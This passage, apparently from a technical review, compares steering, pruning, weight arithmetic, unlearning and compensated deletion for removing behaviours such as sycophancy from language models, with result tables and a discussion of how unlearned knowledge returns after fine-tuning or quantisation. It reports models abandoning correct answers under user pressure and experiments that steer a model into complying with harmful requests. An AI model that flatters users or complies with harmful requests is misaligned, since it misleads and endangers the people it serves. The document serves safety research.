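where h is the original activation, n̄ adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

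Another form removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Removing a direction v from an activation h subtracts only the part of h that lies along v. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then v·h is 2, and subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Adding a direction instead shifts every activation by the same amount, including those on prompts where the behaviour would not have appeared.

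Not every behaviour responds to steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found a reliable direction for 52 of 67 behaviours on two models and 47 on the third.

Steering is also easy to undo, because an operator only has to set α to zero. This helps when a developer is testing an intervention, but steering offers no protection once the weights are public, since users can run the model without it. Building the direction into the weights would make the intervention more permanent. A neuron with activity a(x) adds a(x)d to the activations, where d is a column of a weight matrix. Changing that column by δ adds a further a(x)δ. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that this amounts to steering only when the neuron is active. Deleting the column is the special case δ = −d.

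### Pruning, steering and prompting on the same questions

Shapira and colleagues compared their sycophancy pruning with steering and with written instructions. They built the steering direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the user suggested a wrong answer, and added it once, at the last token of the prompt. The instruction in the table was to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of questions on which the model abandoned a correct answer, and the last column gives the average across the 12 ability tests.

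| Model and method | Same wording as target set | User objects after the answer | User argues for a wrong answer | Trivia, % correct | Average ability, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 57.4 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| Pruning | 37.5 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| Steering | 55.0 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 21.6 | 57.4 |
| Written instruction | 21.8 | 25.1 | 79.2 | 37.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 51.3 | 38.1 | 72.1 | 39.6 | 57.4 |
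| Pruning | 29.4 | 14.8 | 45.5 | 40.2 | 57.4 |
| Steering | 50.3 | 33.3 | 66.4 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| Written instruction | 48.3 | 31.9 | 70.1 | 22.4 | 54.9 |

Steering barely reduced sycophancy in these conditions, and it lowered Llama's trivia score by about two thirds. It worked better when users said which answer they wanted, reducing Llama's sycophancy rate from 57.7% to 40.5%, almost as far as pruning did. But on moral questions, it doubled how often Llama reversed its judgement under pressure from the user, from 33% to 66% of cases.

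The written instruction worked better than pruning on Llama, except when the user offered an argument, but it also badly damaged general ability. It had little effect on Qwen. A more forceful instruction, which told the model to put truth ahead of the user's approval, was less effective and less harmful on Llama, but it cut Qwen's trivia score to 20.4%.

Steering was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Shapira and colleagues chose the layer and strength that most favoured the correct answer over the suggested one, with no limit on harm to the model's other behaviour, whereas pruning used a retain set to limit such harm. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this version of steering than against steering in general.

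Like pruning, steering and written instructions also made the models less willing to accept good corrections. Shapira and colleagues measured how much each method reduced the models' willingness to adopt a claim from the user, and from a source described as reliable. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.90 on the open models and 0.87 on the frontier models, which they tested with instructions only. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet they weakened both responses. Since such different methods all have this effect, the two responses are probably linked within the models, and compensated deletion would probably weaken both too.

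They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and predicts whether a reply is sycophantic. A probe doesn't change the model's behaviour, but a developer could use one to decide when to steer. It was right 99.5% of the time on new paraphrases of the user's suggestion, but only 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing, when the user objected after the answer. Even then, it scored a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one 79% of the time, so the problem was more the cut-off for calling a reply sycophantic than the probe itself. A developer would need to reset the cut-off for each kind of pressure, which requires examples of each.

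### How many other behaviours does steering change?

Researchers have measured the side effects of steering far more widely than those of deletion. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steering one behaviour changed the other in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disturbance doesn't explain the changes.

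About 64% of the variation in the side effects lies along one axis, from terse to elaborate and forthcoming. Other links between behaviours are harder to predict because they are not symmetrical. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two directions is the same whichever one is steered, so it can't predict both effects. A method that traces how a direction spreads through the model's later layers did better, correctly predicting whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

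Across three models and five steering methods, *SteeringSafety* (2025) recorded 990 results outside the target, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 showed no change. The harmful changes were also larger, making up 84.3% of the total when each change was weighted by its squared size.

This doesn't prove that steering does more collateral damage than deletion, because nobody appears to have scored a pruned model on 67 behaviours. A similar survey after B-TAP or a compensated deletion might find just as many changes.

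### Compensation applied to steering

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, reduce side effects with a calculation close to layer-wise OBS. Their method, COAST, scales the activation h and the target direction d to length 1. It then looks for a new activation x, also of length 1, that minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to d·x = α.

Here α is the required alignment with the target direction, and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Layer-wise OBS calculates the same matrix, up to a constant factor, from a layer's inputs. Without the length condition, the solution would be the general rule from earlier, with activations in place of weights.

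Suppose Σ has the same entries as in the earlier two-weight example, 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, and the activation has to move by 1 along its first coordinate. Plain steering shifts it by δ = (1, 0), for which δᵀΣδ is 1. The general rule shifts it by δ = (1, −0.8), which lowers δᵀΣδ to 0.36. The inner product of the shift with the common pattern (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.2, but with the rare pattern (1, −1) it rises from 1 to 1.8. As with weights, the general rule disturbs common inputs less and rare inputs more.

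In one experiment, plain steering made Gemma-2-9B-IT comply with 30–40% of harmful requests, but reduced its performance on other tasks by 10–20%. The experiments steer towards harmful answers because success is easy to measure. Nguyen and colleagues report that COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain steering at the same success rate, with 0.9–4% overhead when running the model. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell steadily as the quantity that COAST minimises rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

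This suggests that the covariance of ordinary activations helps predict collateral damage, which is encouraging for compensated deletion. But COAST, like layer-wise OBS, does not account for how sensitive later layers are to each direction.

### Weight arithmetic

Weight arithmetic falls between fine-tuning and steering. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model, subtracts the original weights from the new ones, and keeps the difference, often called a task vector:

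τ = θ_finetuned − θ_base.

Adding a multiple of τ to the original model strengthens whatever the model learned in fine-tuning, and subtracting it should do the reverse. To reduce sycophancy, one could train a copy to give in more often, then subtract the resulting weight change from the original. As with steering, a single number sets the strength, and anyone who has saved τ can undo the edit. As with fine-tuning, the edit can change every weight and adds no computation when the model runs.

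Orgad and colleagues cite several uses of this idea to suppress harmful behaviour. Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026), found that the weight changes behind emergent misalignment share directions. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that deletions chosen using one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another kind.

Under the quadratic approximation, this method has a weakness because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't choose τ to minimise ½τᵀHτ, the predicted increase in loss. Another edit could have the same first-order effect on the target with a smaller predicted increase, and the general rule would find it. Comparing the two methods on sycophancy would show how much the curvature calculation helps, but I have found no such comparison.

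### Erased or only suppressed?

A removed behaviour can return after further training or compression. Deeb and Roger proposed a general test of whether a method has removed facts from a model. The tester fine-tunes the model on some of the facts that should be gone, then asks it about the rest. The facts are chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. If the information has gone, accuracy on the rest should therefore stay low. If accuracy rises, the model still contained those facts and had only stopped stating them.

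*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* tested RMU, a version of GradDiff, and training on random wrong answers, and none passed its test. On all four datasets, no method came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts once the model had been fine-tuned on the others. The paper concludes that such methods are more like training a model to refuse than like erasure. Its results date from 2024 and don't cover K-FADE or any kind of deletion.

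One commenter on the post objected that the test could be too strict, because related training might quickly fill the gap left by even a perfect removal. The reply was that anyone trying to misuse the model could exploit the same gap. That seems right if the concern is misuse, but it doesn't explain what happened inside the model.

The test doesn't apply directly to sycophancy, which doesn't consist of independent facts. Orgad and colleagues ran a looser version of the test when they fine-tuned pruned models. The fine-tuning largely restored harmful answers, but some had the form of harmful instructions without usable content, so the deletions may have removed a little of that content.

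K-FADE did no better against training on related material, as described earlier. McKinney and colleagues also fine-tuned the altered models on Wikipedia text, which has little to do with weapons. K-FADE held up best in this test. After 200 steps of eight passages each, the models treated with RMU and ELM had returned to their original scores on the biology questions.

A developer who still controls the weights can respond by applying the removal again. McKinney and colleagues save the difference between the unlearned model and the original, and add it to a fine-tuned model:

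θ_new = θ_finetuned + (θ_unlearned − θ_base).

Reapplying an unlearning update after fine-tuning is a form of weight arithmetic, with the update in place of a task vector. It lowered the biology score again even when the fine-tuning data came from the forget set itself, and K-FADE's update transferred better than those of RMU and ELM. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model through an online service could reapply the update after every job at almost no cost, but this can't help once the weights are public.

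Compensated deletion would need a slightly different procedure. If the original weight was 0.5, the saved change is −0.5, so if fine-tuning has moved that weight to 0.55, adding the saved change leaves 0.05 instead of zero. The developer would have to set the weight to zero and recalculate the compensation for the other weights' new values.

Quantisation can bring knowledge back without any training. Ataee and Triantafillou list it among the known ways to recover unlearned material, and Khan and Sohel's results at 4 bits, mentioned earlier, are an example. Four-bit storage allows only 16 values within each group of weights. If those values are 0.02 apart, an unlearning step that moves a weight from 0.051 to 0.053 has no effect after quantisation, because both round to 0.06. An edit made of many small changes can largely disappear this way.

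Quantisation may be less likely to undo a deletion, since a weight set to zero normally stays at zero. But it could erase part of the compensation, which usually consists of small changes to many surviving weights. The removal would then survive better than the compensation, the opposite of what happens in unlearning. No one seems to have tested this. Calculating the compensation after choosing the 4-bit values, as GPTQ does for rounding errors, might avoid the loss.

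Behavioural tests can also miss how much a model has changed internally. Ataee and Triantafillou compare the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix before and after unlearning. They do this for the target text, closely related material that the model should retain, and general text. On Llama-3.1-8B, two of their 12 methods, ATU and RSV, changed the diagonal by only 0.03% on the target. RMU changed it by 7.1% on the target, 6.0% on related material and 0.2% on general text, so a check on general text alone would have missed nearly all of the change. The figure for related material is uncertain enough that RMU may not have affected the target more than the related material. A large change doesn't prove erasure, but measuring the change on related material would be a useful addition to any test of a compensated edit.

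### The methods side by side

The last column concerns evidence for removing a behaviour or a body of knowledge, and leaves out evidence from compression.

| Method | Data needed | Computation | Reversibility | Known collateral damage | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the target data | All the training data, with the target identified | A full training run | Only by returning to the old weights or training on the data again | Loss of anything else learned only from the removed data | The standard for data removal, but undefined for most behaviours |
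| Fine-tuning | Examples of better answers | About 30 minutes on one processor for a small model, plus the search for a method | Lasting effect under further training largely untested | Small on three ability tests, with little else measured | Good for ten failures, including one test on a production-grade model |
| Steering | Paired prompts with and without the behaviour | Very little to set up, and a small cost whenever the model runs | Immediate | Changes in 22 to 33 other behaviours, and sometimes large losses of ability | Extensive on side effects, but weak results on sycophancy in a direct comparison |
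| Weight arithmetic | Fine-tuning data for the behaviour | One fine-tuning run and an addition | Subtract the saved difference | No comparison with deletion | Limited for the purpose considered here |
| Targeted pruning | Target set and retain set | Gradients on about 1,000 examples | Restore the saved weights, while fine-tuning largely restores harmful answers | Over-refusal and weaker response to good corrections | Direct tests on harmful answers and sycophancy |
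| K-FADE | Forget set and retain set | A curvature estimate, usually repeated for each step | Fine-tuning restores the knowledge, but the saved update can suppress it again | Garbled answers on related subjects | Good for knowledge, none for sycophancy |
| Model editing | New answers and a sample of ordinary text | Minutes to hours for thousands of edits | Restore the saved weights, while later fine-tuning removes some edits | From almost none to complete breakdown, depending on the method | Strong for facts, weak for behaviours |
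| Compensated deletion | Target set and retain set | Gradients and an approximate inverse Hessian | Restore the saved weights, with no tests of fine-tuning or quantisation | Small on data like the retain set, unmeasured elsewhere | One study of data removal, none of a behaviour |
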